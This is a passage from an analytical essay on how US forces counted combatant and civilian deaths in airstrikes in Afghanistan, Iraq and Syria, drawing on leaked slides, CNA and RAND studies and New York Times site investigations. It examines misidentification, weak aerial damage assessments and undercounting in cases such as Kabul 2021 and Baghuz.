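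The Intercept does not explain what the score measured. It could have been confidence in Munib's role, in his location or in the whole case against him. To check whether such scores were reliable, someone would have to find out how often strikes with a score of nine or more killed the right man.

Less than a week later, analysts picked up signals from a compound where Munib was known to sleep. A Reaper drone filmed a man in a robe and white cap, and the analysts linked the image to the signals. The man walked up a ridge with two others, went back inside and came out again. The crew registered a positive identification and fired. The task force then watched people collect the remains.

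The report recorded one EKIA and listed the jackpot as "pending", so the military had counted the dead man as an enemy before confirming that he was Munib. If he turned out to be somebody else, the mission would not count as a jackpot, but under the rule the source described he would remain an EKIA unless evidence cleared him. The totals would then count a man mistaken for the target the same way as a fighter killed while standing next to the target. The entry also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the EKIA totals on other slides include jackpots, since the only person killed was the suspected Munib and he was counted as an EKIA.

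On 9 November, five days after the drone strike, the operational headquarters of the NATO-led coalition announced that an Afghan and coalition force had killed Munib in Kunar (ISAF Joint Command, 2012). The announcement dated his death to 8 November and did not mention a drone. The Intercept asked whether NATO had disguised a US drone strike as a joint operation, or whether the drone had killed another man and a later operation had killed Munib.

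The coalition's announcement of Munib's death did not mention a drone, but other coalition announcements suggest that its wording could cover a drone strike. In September, ISAF Joint Command reported that an al-Qaeda facilitator had died in a "security operation" in Kunar, then explained that an airstrike had killed him. That announcement also came four days after the event, so a delay was not unusual. The date given for Munib's death is harder to explain. A press officer may have confused the day he died with the day analysts confirmed his death, but the only evidence for this is the gap between the dates. If the announced date was right, the drone had killed an unidentified man in a case with a confidence level above nine.

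The source said that confirming a jackpot could take days of monitoring calls and talking to informants, and that neither method was perfect. The military made that effort to establish whether its target was dead, but the slides contain no sign of a similar effort for the other people killed.

### The people who were not targets

At his sentencing in 2021, Hale told the court that "sometimes nine out of 10 people killed are innocent" (The Intercept, 2021). He may have had particular strikes in mind, but the Haymaker table does not support this as a general claim. It shows that nearly nine in ten of those killed were not the target, and such a person could have been the target's bodyguard or deputy, or an uninvolved neighbour.

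The coalition's announcements from the same province and months describe several kinds of people killed alongside a target, although no source connects these strikes to Haymaker. On 3 August 2012 an airstrike killed Mufti Assad, described as al-Qaeda's leader in Kunar, and a man ISAF Joint Command named as his deputy. If Assad was the only target, the deputy would be a non-jackpot but hardly a false positive. On 18 August an airstrike killed a Taliban district leader, his deputy and others among what ISAF Joint Command called "dozens of heavily armed insurgents". If that strike was part of Haymaker, it alone could account for a substantial part of the 155 deaths.

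Other announcements give far less detail about the companions. The announcement of the September strike on the al-Qaeda facilitator reported that it also killed "two other insurgents", but didn't name them or describe what they had done. In December the Long War Journal (2012), which tracks operations against militant groups, reported the death of Gul, a man with alleged ties to al-Qaeda, in Kunar. It described two others as insurgents and said they had not been identified.

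The coalition said that the strikes of 3 and 18 August had harmed no civilians. For the 18 August strike, it relied on an "initial follow-on assessment" and published the result the next day, without explaining how the assessment had established the status of dozens of people. Mawlawi Shahzada Shahid, a cleric from Kunar, investigated a later strike, in September 2013, for the Afghan president and concluded that it had killed more civilians than the three the US military acknowledged. He told Morgan that an armed shepherd looked no different from an armed guerrilla from the air.

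Only one of the leaked documents explicitly mentions civilian casualties. It covers a year of missions across Afghanistan by Task Force 3-10, the special operations unit responsible for the country, and lists 14 civilian casualty "events". The source, who had read reports on these missions, called the figure "highly suspect" but gave no alternative. There is no civilian count for Haymaker itself, so the share of the 155 who were mislabelled could fall anywhere in a wide range.

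### Why raids provide better evidence

Raids also caught many people who were not the target. Of the 61 prisoners taken in the five months, 48 were not jackpots. Because they were alive, interrogators could ask who they were, compare their answers with those of other prisoners and villagers, and examine their phones and papers. The military could then correct its first impression. An airstrike kills the person interrogators would have questioned and may destroy his phone and papers.

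The 48 prisoners could therefore have provided a check on the EKIA label, but the slides do not record what became of them. If 40 had proved to be fighters, that would have been evidence that people found with targets in these valleys were usually fighters. If only ten had, the military would have had good reason to doubt its labels for the companions killed in airstrikes.

The Task Force 3-10 figures cover a much larger set of cases. In more than 1,800 night operations from September 2011 to September 2012, US forces captured or killed 1,239 targets and 709 "associates". They reported firing shots in fewer than 9 percent of missions, so they probably took most of these people alive. The task force could have learned how reliably association indicated that someone was a fighter by comparing the associates' status after questioning with what it had assumed before the raids.

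Such a comparison would have needed care, because planners may have chosen raids for different places and targets than airstrikes, so the people captured might not resemble those killed. Prisoners also sometimes lie, and interrogators can mistake an innocent man's denial for a cover story.

A late check can also mislead. Early in the war, a business rival falsely denounced Haji Matin, a timber trader in Kunar's Korengal valley, as a militant. US forces bombed his house and killed several of his relatives, and he became a powerful insurgent leader. Anyone who checked his status years later would have found a real enemy and might have concluded that the original information was correct.

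According to The Intercept, the Pentagon's 2013 study of operations in Yemen and Somalia recommended more captures because interrogations and seized material produced intelligence. In 2011 and 2012, captures made up only a quarter of operations in the Horn of Africa, and foreign forces apparently carried out all of them. In Afghanistan, JSOC later moved further towards airstrikes. By August 2015 it had drastically reduced its night raids, according to a Foreign Policy report that The Intercept cites.

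## What ground investigations found in Afghanistan

After an airstrike, sending someone to look at the bodies and talk to relatives and neighbours is the nearest substitute for questioning prisoners. The United States had troops in much of Afghanistan, and after several disastrous strikes it began sending them to inspect sites when it could. Analysts could then compare what aircrews believed they had hit with what people found on the ground.

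Many of the published findings come from Larry Lewis of CNA, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US military. He had analysed about two thousand incidents of civilian harm when he wrote *Hidden Negligence* for Just Security in 2021. Much of his data is secret, so outsiders can check his conclusions only against incidents that became public.

### How misidentified civilians disappear from the record

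*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis report that Lewis wrote for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, found that misidentification, more than collateral damage to bystanders, was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. A crew that causes collateral damage may have seen people near the target whom it did not consider fighters, and it can report them. But a crew that mistakes civilians for fighters reports them as dead fighters, and the military learns the truth later, if at all, as Lewis and Vavrichek point out. This can happen without any rule that counts the dead as combatants, because staff who record every death in good faith may still be recording the mistaken belief that led to the strike. US forces in Afghanistan initially counted misidentified civilians as enemy dead and corrected the error only when a later assessment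 re-examined the assumptions behind the count.

Soldiers and aircrews killed farmers who were digging drainage ditches because the farmers seemed to be burying bombs. They also mistook farm tools for weapons. In other cases, they assumed that people close to fighters were fighters too.

An attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 combined both kinds of mistake. US special forces knew which direction enemy fighters were in. A drone crew looked along that line and found "the nearest thing", as Lewis put it in *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, which was a pair of civilian vehicles. The crew misread what the people in them were doing, and when a third vehicle joined them, the crew considered it hostile too. *Playing a blinder*, a post on Geographical Imaginations, a blog about military violence, describes a plan to use helicopters to stop the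 vehicles and find out what they were doing. Before anyone could carry it out, two attack helicopters fired and killed between 15 and 21 civilians.

Lewis wrote in 2021 that misidentification had caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. He could count only discovered incidents, and misidentification is harder to discover than collateral damage. If investigators had been half as likely to discover a misidentification as a case of collateral damage, for example, its true share would have been two-thirds.

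A Joint Staff review in 2018 nevertheless concluded that there was no such problem. According to Lewis, the review relied largely on interviews with military personnel, and he and Sarah Holewinski, a specialist in civilian protection, added a dissenting footnote. Military personnel were a poor source on this question because those who had carried out mistaken strikes had believed they were attacking fighters, and many would never have learned otherwise.

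### Deh Bala and Farah

Lewis describes two airstrikes that show how a first report can miss such a mistake and what it takes to correct it. In July 2008, US forces bombed people they took for enemy fighters in a wooded part of Deh Bala, a district of Nangarhar province. Local people and the press soon reported many civilian casualties, and Afghan officials said 27 civilians had been killed. A US military spokesman denied it: "At this time we don't believe we've harmed anyone except for the combatants."

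The dead had been walking from one village to another for a wedding. The United States did not acknowledge any civilian deaths until local people had found and identified the bodies. A US inquiry then confirmed dozens of civilian casualties, a term that covers the wounded as well as the dead.

On 4 May 2009, in Farah province, the Taliban ambushed Afghan troops and their US advisers, and US Marines came to help. The Marines called in airstrikes, first against the attackers and then against suspected fighters behind the front line, some of them in village compounds. The Marines inspected the damage from the strikes that had landed close to them, but nobody inspected the compounds. The Marines considered it too dangerous, lacked the supplies to stay, and thought the Afghan force would handle whatever came next.

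When reports of civilian deaths emerged, General David McKiernan, who commanded the NATO-led coalition, replied that the Taliban claimed civilian casualties "at every event". On 15 May, General James Conway, the head of the Marine Corps, said the military believed the Taliban had killed families with grenades and rifles and then displayed them as victims of the airstrikes. The same day, a team that US Central Command had sent to investigate released an interim report confirming that the airstrikes had caused dozens of civilian casualties.

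The generals had some reason to be suspicious. Lewis and Vavrichek write that insurgents did invent civilian casualties and sometimes caused them on purpose, and that press reports of prominent incidents tended to exaggerate the numbers. But an enemy's habit of lying is weak evidence that a particular claim is false, and McKiernan was responding to a claim about compounds that his own side had not inspected.

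In both cases, the evidence that started the correction came from outside the US military. The large number of casualties also helped bring the correction about. If the bombs in Deh Bala had killed three men on their way to a field, their relatives would still have known who they were, but they might not have found a reporter or an official to listen.

The Farah strike led the coalition to make a serious effort to track civilian casualties. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis dates the first reliable figures to 2009, the eighth year of the war, so nobody can calculate a reliable error rate for the earlier years.

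Before the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), the military had mostly studied incidents one at a time. Lewis, who produced the study with Sarah Sewall of Harvard University and others, said that between 2006 and 2009 the military would investigate an incident, change its guidance and promise that nothing like it would happen again, but then it would. The team instead looked for patterns in several years of incidents and interviewed people across Afghanistan. They described their data as "ranging from robust to mixed quality to nonexistent".

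The coalition's commander used the study's analysis of air operations to revise his orders on the use of force in 2010, and the average toll per incident then fell. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no apparent reduction in the success of missions and no increase in the coalition's own casualties. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the war may have contributed. Still, this is one of the few cases in which a military collected records of its errors, looked for their causes and then recorded fewer errors.

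### What assessments from the air missed

An unpublished Defense Department study found that in 90 percent of the cases it analysed, initial battle damage assessments from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later identified. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* reports the figure, citing a report by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, and the Human Rights Institute at Columbia Law School.

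The Intercept's account does not give the number of cases or explain how the analysts selected them, and both affect how reliable the 90 percent figure is. Even if the cases were a random sample, nine misses in ten would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 percent, while 90 misses in 100 would narrow the range to about 82 to 95 percent.

The figure is a miss rate, the share of strikes already known to have harmed civilians in which the assessment from the air did not detect that harm. It does not measure how often strikes harmed civilians. The table shows two invented air campaigns with the same 90 percent miss rate.

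| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | 20 | 200 |
| Harm noticed from the air | 2 | 20 |
| Harm missed from the air | 18 | 180 |
| Share of all strikes that harmed civilians | 2% | 20% |
| Share of strikes with no harm noticed from the air that had harmed civilians | 1.8% | 18.4% |

In both campaigns, an air force that relied on its own video would find only a tenth of the harmful strikes. But civilians would be ten times safer in campaign A, and a reader can't tell from the 90 percent figure which campaign resembles Afghanistan.

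How cases were selected could have biased the figure in either direction. If commanders sent ground forces mainly when local people disputed an assessment of no civilian harm, the sample would contain too many misses, and the true miss rate would be lower. But the study could not include harmful strikes that nobody investigated on the ground. In most of those, air surveillance had probably missed the harm too, so leaving them out would make the miss rate look too low.

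The published 90 percent figure also combines different kinds of failure. A camera can miss a family sheltering inside a house, or it can show the victims clearly while the analysts mistake them for fighters. Only the second is an error of the targeting classifier, so the figure can't be converted into an estimate of precision. Lewis and Holewinski offer evidence that such errors occurred. They wrote in a 2013 article, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), that operations in Afghanistan were "replete with examples" in which the attackers believed everyone they had hit was a combatant and an investigation later found that many or all were civilians.

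### Drones and manned aircraft

Lewis also used the incident records to compare types of aircraft, and found that a drone strike in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011 was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by manned aircraft. The finding contradicted US officials, who had been calling drone strikes "surgical". Only a summary of the study is public.

The Guardian reported that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties than manned fighter aircraft, but Lewis later told Geographical Imaginations that he had compared rates per engagement, meaning each use of force against a target. When a strike harmed civilians, the average number of casualties was about the same for both types of aircraft. Drones accounted for only 5 to 6 percent of the weapons aircraft released in Afghanistan in that period. If their share of engagements was similar, drones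 would have been responsible for a little over a third of the airstrikes that harmed civilians.

Lewis attributes much of the difference to poor communication. A drone strike involves many people in different places, and too often one of them knew something that would have stopped the attack but didn't pass it on to the person approving it. Drone operators also tended to zoom in on the target just before firing, so they did not see people walking into the area. In Afghanistan, the military dealt with this by having operators zoom out before firing, or by getting a second view from another aircraft or someone on the ground. Crews and analysts had also received too little training in avoiding civilian harm.

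Lewis has said he would not expect the same ratio in another place or period. The published summary doesn't show whether he allowed for differences between drone missions and manned-aircraft missions. If drones more often attacked suspects in or near villages, for example, that would explain part of the gap. The categories also overlap. In Uruzgan, a drone crew picked out the vehicles and helicopters destroyed them, so a comparison by the type of aircraft that fired would attribute that mistake to manned aircraft.

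The comparison also depends on how the casualties were discovered. Manned aircraft often supported troops in battle, and those troops could sometimes inspect the site. If ground forces seldom followed up drone strikes, more of the harm from drones would have gone unnoticed, and the true ratio would be above ten. But drones can stay overhead after an attack and record people carrying away the dead, which might make mistaken drone strikes easier to find.

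### How often investigators visited the site

Even when the US military opened an investigation into civilian harm, its investigators usually didn't go to the site. Center for Civilians in Conflict's *In Search of Answers*, the source of the 90 percent figure, analyses 228 US military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators visited the site in 16 percent of them (about 36) and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent (about 49).

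Many of the investigations relied entirely on military records and military witnesses, according to *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*, a Just Security article by members of the research team. If the military mistook civilians for fighters, those records contain the mistake, and the witnesses may still believe it.

Investigators cannot always visit the site, as the Marines in Farah found. Some instead asked witnesses to meet them elsewhere or had local partners collect photographs and physical evidence. Investigators who did neither rarely explained why, and commanding officers and legal reviewers accepted their conclusions anyway.

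The 228 cases may not be typical. The US military carried out thousands of assessments and investigations of civilian casualties over 18 years, according to Mahanty (2020), whose team analysed the 228. The 16 percent also can't be combined with the 90 percent from the Defense Department's study, because the two figures describe different sets of cases. But if ground investigations were better than aerial ones by as much as that study suggests, most of the 228 investigations lacked the evidence most likely to change the initial finding.

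A strike that nobody complains about may never be investigated. General Frank McKenzie, who led Central Command, told PBS in December 2021 that the military investigates civilian casualties "when we know about it". The military often doesn't know about civilian casualties when it has misidentified the dead as combatants.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The last known US airstrike before American troops left Afghanistan hit a car in a family's courtyard in Kabul. A few days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed more than a hundred people during the evacuation from the city's airport, and US commanders expected another attack. Reuters reported on the day of the strike that it had killed a suspected suicide car bomber, as the newsletter writer Isaac Saul recalled.

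A military spokesperson said there had been "significant secondary explosions", implying that the car was full of explosives. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike", according to Reason's *Military Drone Strike That Killed Afghan Aid Worker, Children*. At an early Pentagon briefing, a reporter said a former bomb-disposal technician had examined photographs of the scene for him and found none of the typical signs of a secondary explosion. Forever Wars' *Victims of A Drone Strike, Momentarily Visible* reports that General Hank Taylor of the Joint Staff insisted there had been one.

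Reporters from the New York Times and the Washington Post then reconstructed what had happened. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US aid organisation. The Times used security-camera footage to trace his last day almost minute by minute, and the movements that had looked suspicious from the air appeared to be his ordinary work. Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021) recounts that he and a colleague had filled water jugs for his family because his neighbourhood was short of water. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children.

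For about two weeks the United States maintained that Ahmadi was a militant linked to Islamic State, according to an opinion article in the San Francisco Chronicle (2021). Then the Pentagon admitted that he was an aid worker. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated and found failures in communication and in confirming the target, according to an Associated Press report quoted by Common Dreams (2021). The military had been looking for a Toyota Corolla possibly connected to a threat, but had followed Ahmadi's car instead. "We actually never ended up tracking the actual Toyota Corolla," Said told reporters, as reported by The Intercept (2021).

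Said blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. According to Lewis, Said found that it had affected both the decision to strike and the assessment afterwards. Analysts who expected a car full of explosives interpreted the blast as proof of explosives, so their assessment was not an independent test, even though it used new video.

Said called the strike unique and advised against generalizing from it to other strikes. Lewis replied that he had seen its failures many times, including people outside the camera's frame and information that didn't reach the crew. The CIA had reportedly seen children at the site but could not warn the drone operators in time. Said had a point about the time pressure, since crews often have longer to study a suspect. But the pressure helps explain the mistaken decision more than the mistaken assessment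 afterwards, because extra time before a strike does not put anyone at the site after it.

Nobody was disciplined. The Pentagon said it would change its procedures, and it later produced an action plan on civilian harm. Its internal watchdog, the DoW Inspector General (2026), reported that it had not fully implemented any of the plan's objectives by the end of the 2025 fiscal year.

Conditions were unusually favourable for discovering the mistake. The strike was in a capital city where the Times had been reporting for years, and security cameras had recorded the driver's movements. His employer, an American organisation, could identify him, and seven of the dead were children. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The August 29 Drone Strike in Kabul* (2021) asks what would have happened without the newspapers' work. The military might eventually have found the error, but its own assessment had suggested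 there was none. An innocent man killed on a hillside during Operation Haymaker would have had no security footage of his last day and probably no reporter asking about him.

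## The air war against Islamic State: official counts and site visits

In August 2014 a US-led coalition began bombing Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. Local forces did most of the fighting on the ground, so the coalition had few troops of its own to inspect bombed buildings. Even so, by April 2016 the Pentagon was reporting that American airstrikes had killed 25,000 ISIS fighters and 21 civilians.

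The journalist Azmat Khan doubted these numbers and began visiting strike sites. She and other New York Times reporters later compared what they found there with the military's records. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces their 2021 articles.

### What made a report "credible"

The coalition learned of possible civilian deaths from its own personnel, such as a pilot who saw a body in the rubble, or from relatives, journalists and groups like Airwars. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) describes how the coalition handled these reports. Congress required the assessment, which the research organisation RAND carried out with CNA. Larry Lewis co-wrote it, so it is not fully independent of his earlier work on Afghanistan.

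Staff first searched the strike logs for a coalition attack that matched the report's date and place. If they found one, they asked the unit that carried it out for video, chat logs and any damage assessment. They rated the report "credible" if they thought it more likely than not that the coalition had killed or injured civilians. Officials interpreted "more likely than not" as a probability of 51 percent.

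Most reports never reached the video review stage. Of the reports staff rated not credible, they closed about a quarter for lack of detail, such as a specific location or a 48-hour period for the deaths. They rejected more than half because they found either no strike in the area or too many possible matches.

The coalition had to sort a large number of claims, some of them surely false, but it used "not credible" both for claims that staff had disproved and for real deaths that they could not match to a log entry. When the deaths were real, the military recorded no error, and any victims the unit had reported as fighters stayed on record as fighters.

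The strike logs were incomplete. Staff sometimes entered strikes by hand, and one US operator told McNerney and colleagues that data was missing, "but I can't tell you how much". A single entry could also cover many attacks. On 13 November 2015, the military counted 17 attacks in and around Ramadi as one strike. In the 16th of these attacks, a crew fired on a building after seeing someone drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. Analysts who reviewed the footage on a large screen concluded that the object was a small person, probably a child. Khan searched at the coordinates the military had supplied and in the area shown in the report's satellite image, but never found the site. If a relative had reported a death at one of the 17 locations, staff checking the logged coordinates could have concluded that no strike had taken place there.

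Staff also searched the wrong locations. After reports that a strike had hit a funeral in West Mosul in January 2017, an officer looked for strikes around the nearest cemetery, found none and closed the case. The mourners had gathered at the dead man's home, and the Times found that the bomb had killed eleven people.

Even when staff found a matching strike, they applied a stricter standard than the official one. McNerney and colleagues found that, for strikes on buildings, staff often rejected a report because the military's own images showed no civilian casualties, although such images can't show bodies under a collapsed roof. The RAND team also reports that aerial video had missed the casualties in 19 of 21 cases in Afghanistan, which appears to be the basis for the 90 percent finding.

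If video misses most deaths, a video without bodies is weak evidence that nobody died. Suppose that a witness's account and a matching log entry make it 60 percent likely that a strike on a house killed civilians. If video misses such deaths nine times in ten and never shows bodies that aren't there, then seeing no bodies lowers the probability only to 57 percent:

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.57

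The report would still meet the official standard, but staff who wanted to see a body would reject it.

This seems to have happened after US forces bombed a school in the Raqqa area of Syria on 20 March 2017, believing that 30 ISIS fighters were using it. The military rated reports of civilian deaths not credible because no military photo or video confirmed them. Human Rights Watch and United Nations investigators then interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and found that civilians had been living in the school and only a few had survived. The military changed its rating after Human Rights Watch sent it the new information.

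The 2018 Joint Staff review examined 191 incidents that the military had rated credible. Military sources had helped identify all but 23 of them, yet reports from outsiders accounted for 58 percent of the casualties identified from 2015 to 2017. The RAND team attributes this to military sources being good at detecting a few people hit in the open or in vehicles but poor at detecting larger numbers killed inside buildings.

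### The finding that one strike in five killed civilians

The coalition's procedure began with a report that civilians had died. Khan and Anand Gopal, a journalist with a background in statistical research, started from the strikes instead, so they could also find deaths that nobody had reported to the coalition. *The Uncounted*, their November 2017 article in the New York Times Magazine, reported that one in five of the strikes they identified killed civilians.

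Common Dreams (2017) reports that they visited nearly 150 sites, but the one-in-five rate comes from a survey of 103. Those 103 sites were in Qaiyara, a town south of Mosul, in nearby Shura, and in the Aden district of East Mosul. Khan had first visited Qaiyara a little over a month after the bombing there ended, when the Pentagon had not acknowledged any civilian deaths in the town. At least five of the first ten or so sites she saw had civilian casualties. The lower rate in the full survey suggests why the systematic approach mattered, since a reporter who visits only the most conspicuous ruins may find an unusually high number of deaths.

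At each site, the reporters had to establish that an airstrike, rather than some other attack, had caused the damage. They interviewed survivors and relatives, collected names and photographs of the dead, and checked satellite images and social media.

Democracy Now!'s *Damning New Report Shows U.S. Airstrikes* (2017) reports that, by the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157. The rate the reporters found was 31 times as high.

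It is harder to say whether the higher rate applied to all of Iraq. If the 103 strikes had been a random sample, the about 21 that killed civilians would be compatible with a national rate of roughly 13 to 30 percent. But the reporters had chosen three areas, and the sites Khan first visited in Qaiyara were all residential. Many other strikes presumably hit vehicles and fighting positions away from homes, where fewer civilians were at risk.

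The official figure looks much too low even if the three areas were far from typical. Suppose that only a tenth of the 14,000 strikes hit places like them, that one in five of those strikes killed civilians, and that the other nine-tenths killed none. That would still be 280 strikes that killed civilians, more than three times the official 89. The share of official strikes that killed civilians may also have been higher than the share of sites, because the reporters counted individual sites, while one coalition "strike" could include many attacks.

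GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, reports Khan's claim that the rate stayed the same across far more strikes. Her later site visits can't establish that, because she mostly chose places where someone had already reported civilian deaths.

The one in five strikes that killed civilians did not necessarily all hit mistaken targets, since a bomb that hits a real fighter can also kill his neighbours. For about half of these strikes, or about one in ten of all strikes, the reporters found no discernible ISIS target nearby, and they suspected poor or outdated intelligence. However, they could seldom learn what the attackers had been aiming at, and fighters might have left without the neighbours knowing they had been there.

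### What the military's assessments contained

The case of Basim Razzo, who survived a 2015 strike on his home in East Mosul, led Khan to the military's records. The strike killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. US intelligence had identified the house as a car-bomb factory. Khan obtained the military's report on the strike through a freedom of information request. According to the report, surveillance had covered the house for only 95 minutes over several weeks, and "no overtly nefarious activity was observed".

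Analysts had nevertheless found the family's behaviour suspicious. They thought Razzo or his brother opening the gate to a guest was consistent with an ISIS headquarters. They also took the apparent absence of women as confirmation, although women in the household rarely went out under ISIS rule. Almost any family in Mosul would have looked suspicious by these criteria. The report eventually conceded that the attackers might have confused the house with the compound next door.

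Khan requested thousands more reports and sued to get them. The Times received 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments, covering strikes from September 2014 to January 2018. The military had rated 216 of these cases credible, about one in six. Investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. They had visited the site far more often in the 228 formal investigations, in 16 percent of cases, partly because the military had designed the assessments to be quicker. The military recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 percent of the credible cases.

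Times reporters visited the sites of 60 incidents in Iraq and Syria that the military had rated credible, and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. At 35 of the 60 they found the exact place and people who had been there, and they checked the casualties against death certificates, identity documents and hospital records. In Mosul, Khan arrived unannounced and did not at first reveal the military's account. One man said that a missile missed an ISIS member in a wheelchair and a second one hit him. This detail was in the military's report but had never appeared on social media.

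The official death tolls were fairly accurate when the allegation came from an earlier ground investigation by journalists or a non-governmental organisation. In the other credible cases, the Times found nearly twice as many civilian deaths as the military had acknowledged.

Military staff also rejected some true reports of civilian deaths. A strike on 6 January 2017 killed 16 civilians in Zerai, a neighbourhood of Mosul, but staff rejected the allegation after watching 82 seconds of video. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the Times. In another case, a witness correctly reported three bombs in a strike on an electric substation, but staff dismissed his account because he was wrong about the timing of the third bomb and said it had not exploded. The military reversed its assessment after the Times reported at least 18 civilian deaths there.

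The causes of the harm also looked different on the ground:

| | Military's records | Sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases |
| Attackers failed to detect civilians | about 20% | 37% |
| Children among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |

The two columns cover different sets of incidents, and the second set is small. If the 17 percent refers to the 35 confirmed sites, it amounts to six cases. But the difference fits Lewis and Holewinski's dissent to the 2018 review, which predicted that with few troops on the ground the military would undercount misidentifications. The Times's figure may also be too low. Most of its sites came from cases the military had already accepted, and if no one reports that a dead "fighter" was a civilian, his case doesn't enter either column.

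In a series of strikes north of Raqqa in November 2016, as in Kabul in 2021, attackers who expected explosives saw an explosion as proof of them. A special operations task force was looking for an explosives factory and saw white bags in a walled compound, which it took for ammonium nitrate. It struck a truck that had left the compound and observed "secondary explosions". Based on the explosions and the bags, it got approval to strike three buildings. The military's later review contradicted nearly all of the original intelligence, and the bags had most likely contained cotton.

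The largest discrepancy concerned Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. In July 2016 a task force bombed what it believed were ISIS staging areas and reported 85 fighters killed. The military later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have been "intermixed" with them. Khan visited in December 2018 and documented the names of the dead, house by house. She concluded that more than 120 villagers had died in four houses where they were sheltering from the fighting, and survivors told her that ISIS had not been near any of the houses. Survivors may have had reasons to deny that fighters were present, but Khan corroborated the names with local journalists and other sources. If her account is right, many, and perhaps all, of the 85 reported fighters were villagers.

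### Why investigators seldom went

Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, said that investigators might be unable to visit a site in hostile territory or interview people there. McNerney and colleagues consider the danger to US troops a legitimate concern and note that the coalition lacked a large ground force to protect investigators. They add that a military team regularly visited sites of alleged civilian harm in Afghanistan, which was also dangerous.

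Danger justifies delaying a site visit more than it justifies never making one. In 2021, four years after the battle for Mosul, Khan investigated 50 sites in the city in two months, working with a translation student and a local security expert. But military staff rotated often, so by the time an area was safe, the staff who knew about a case had usually left.

The military twice inspected the site of its deadliest acknowledged strike of the war. On 17 March 2017 the coalition bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two ISIS snipers, unaware that it contained explosives and that civilians were sheltering at the bottom. The strike killed 101 civilians according to the RAND assessment, and at least 103 according to the Times. Aerial video could not have shown bodies at the bottom of the collapsed building. Without an inspection or outside reports, the military might have recorded only two dead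 snipers.

Even a review that relied on military records could be difficult. According to McNerney and colleagues, commands stored their data in different systems, and some of the staff who assessed civilian casualties had no access to the classified network that held the official damage assessments. When the military replaced its archive of strike video, one official had to fly to another country to fetch a hard copy of the old database. Video was hardest to find for self-defence strikes, which crews had not planned. After one intense series of strikes in Iraq, ten people worked full-time to reconstruct three days of bombing.

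Footage of a strike's aftermath often lasted only seconds or minutes, and rescuers might wait longer than that for fear of a second strike. One anonymous analyst told the Times that superiors often had the cameras turned away when they knew they had "hit a bad target". No second source in the Pulitzer Prizes collection confirms that claim.

Special operations forces kept better records, in a database that linked each strike to the earlier intelligence, the damage assessment and any later allegations of civilian deaths. RAND's researchers suggest it as a possible model for the rest of the military. But such a database is useful only if its entries are accurate, and an Air Force lawyer accused a special operations unit of falsifying entries after a strike near the Syrian town of Baghuz.

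### Baghuz

In March 2019 the last ISIS fighters in Syria were trapped in a camp beside the Euphrates at Baghuz, along with tens of thousands of women and children. On 18 March Task Force 9, a secret US special operations unit, called in a jet that dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd by the river bank and then two 2,000-pound bombs on the survivors. Central Command said local allies had reported that they were in danger of being overrun. A task force officer had checked the site through a standard-definition drone camera and seen no civilians.

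Air Force staff in Qatar were watching through a better camera. "We just dropped on 50 women and children," one analyst typed. An initial damage assessment put the dead at about 70. The task force then assessed its own strike and reported four civilian deaths.

The day after the strike, civilian observers found piles of dead women and children, and a Syrian human rights group posted photographs. In satellite images taken four days after the strike, the area appears to have been bulldozed, and the Times reported that coalition forces had done it. About a week after the strike, an aid worker saw freshly turned earth and smelled many bodies underneath. The bulldozing may have been done to bury the dead, but it made their age and sex much harder to establish.

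The military still had video from several drones. Within minutes of the strike, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, the Air Force lawyer, had ordered the units involved to preserve it. He pressed his superiors to investigate a possible war crime, and when they did not, he went to the Pentagon's inspector general. Gene Tate, an evaluator there, reviewed the footage and called the task force's civilian toll "an impossibly small number". He could not find the video from the drone the task force had used to call in the strike. The inspector general's office later removed all mention of Baghuz from its report on civilian casualties. Tate says the office forced him out for criticising its inaction. The office disputes his account and says it alerted the proper authorities.

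Central Command first acknowledged the strike in November 2021, after the Times had sent its findings to the command. It said the bombs had killed 80 people: 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 whose status was unclear, partly because women and children in ISIS sometimes took up arms. On these figures, fighters made up between 20 and 95 percent of those killed. Counting the 60 as civilians, under the legal rule for cases of doubt, would put the civilian toll at 64. Three people who had seen the high-definition footage told the Times that only two or three armed men were visible near the crowd.

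The Pentagon then ordered a further review. Its findings, released in 2022, counted most of the dead as fighters and cleared the task force's commander of violating the law of war.

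## Lavender in Gaza: a 90 percent accuracy figure and what stood behind it

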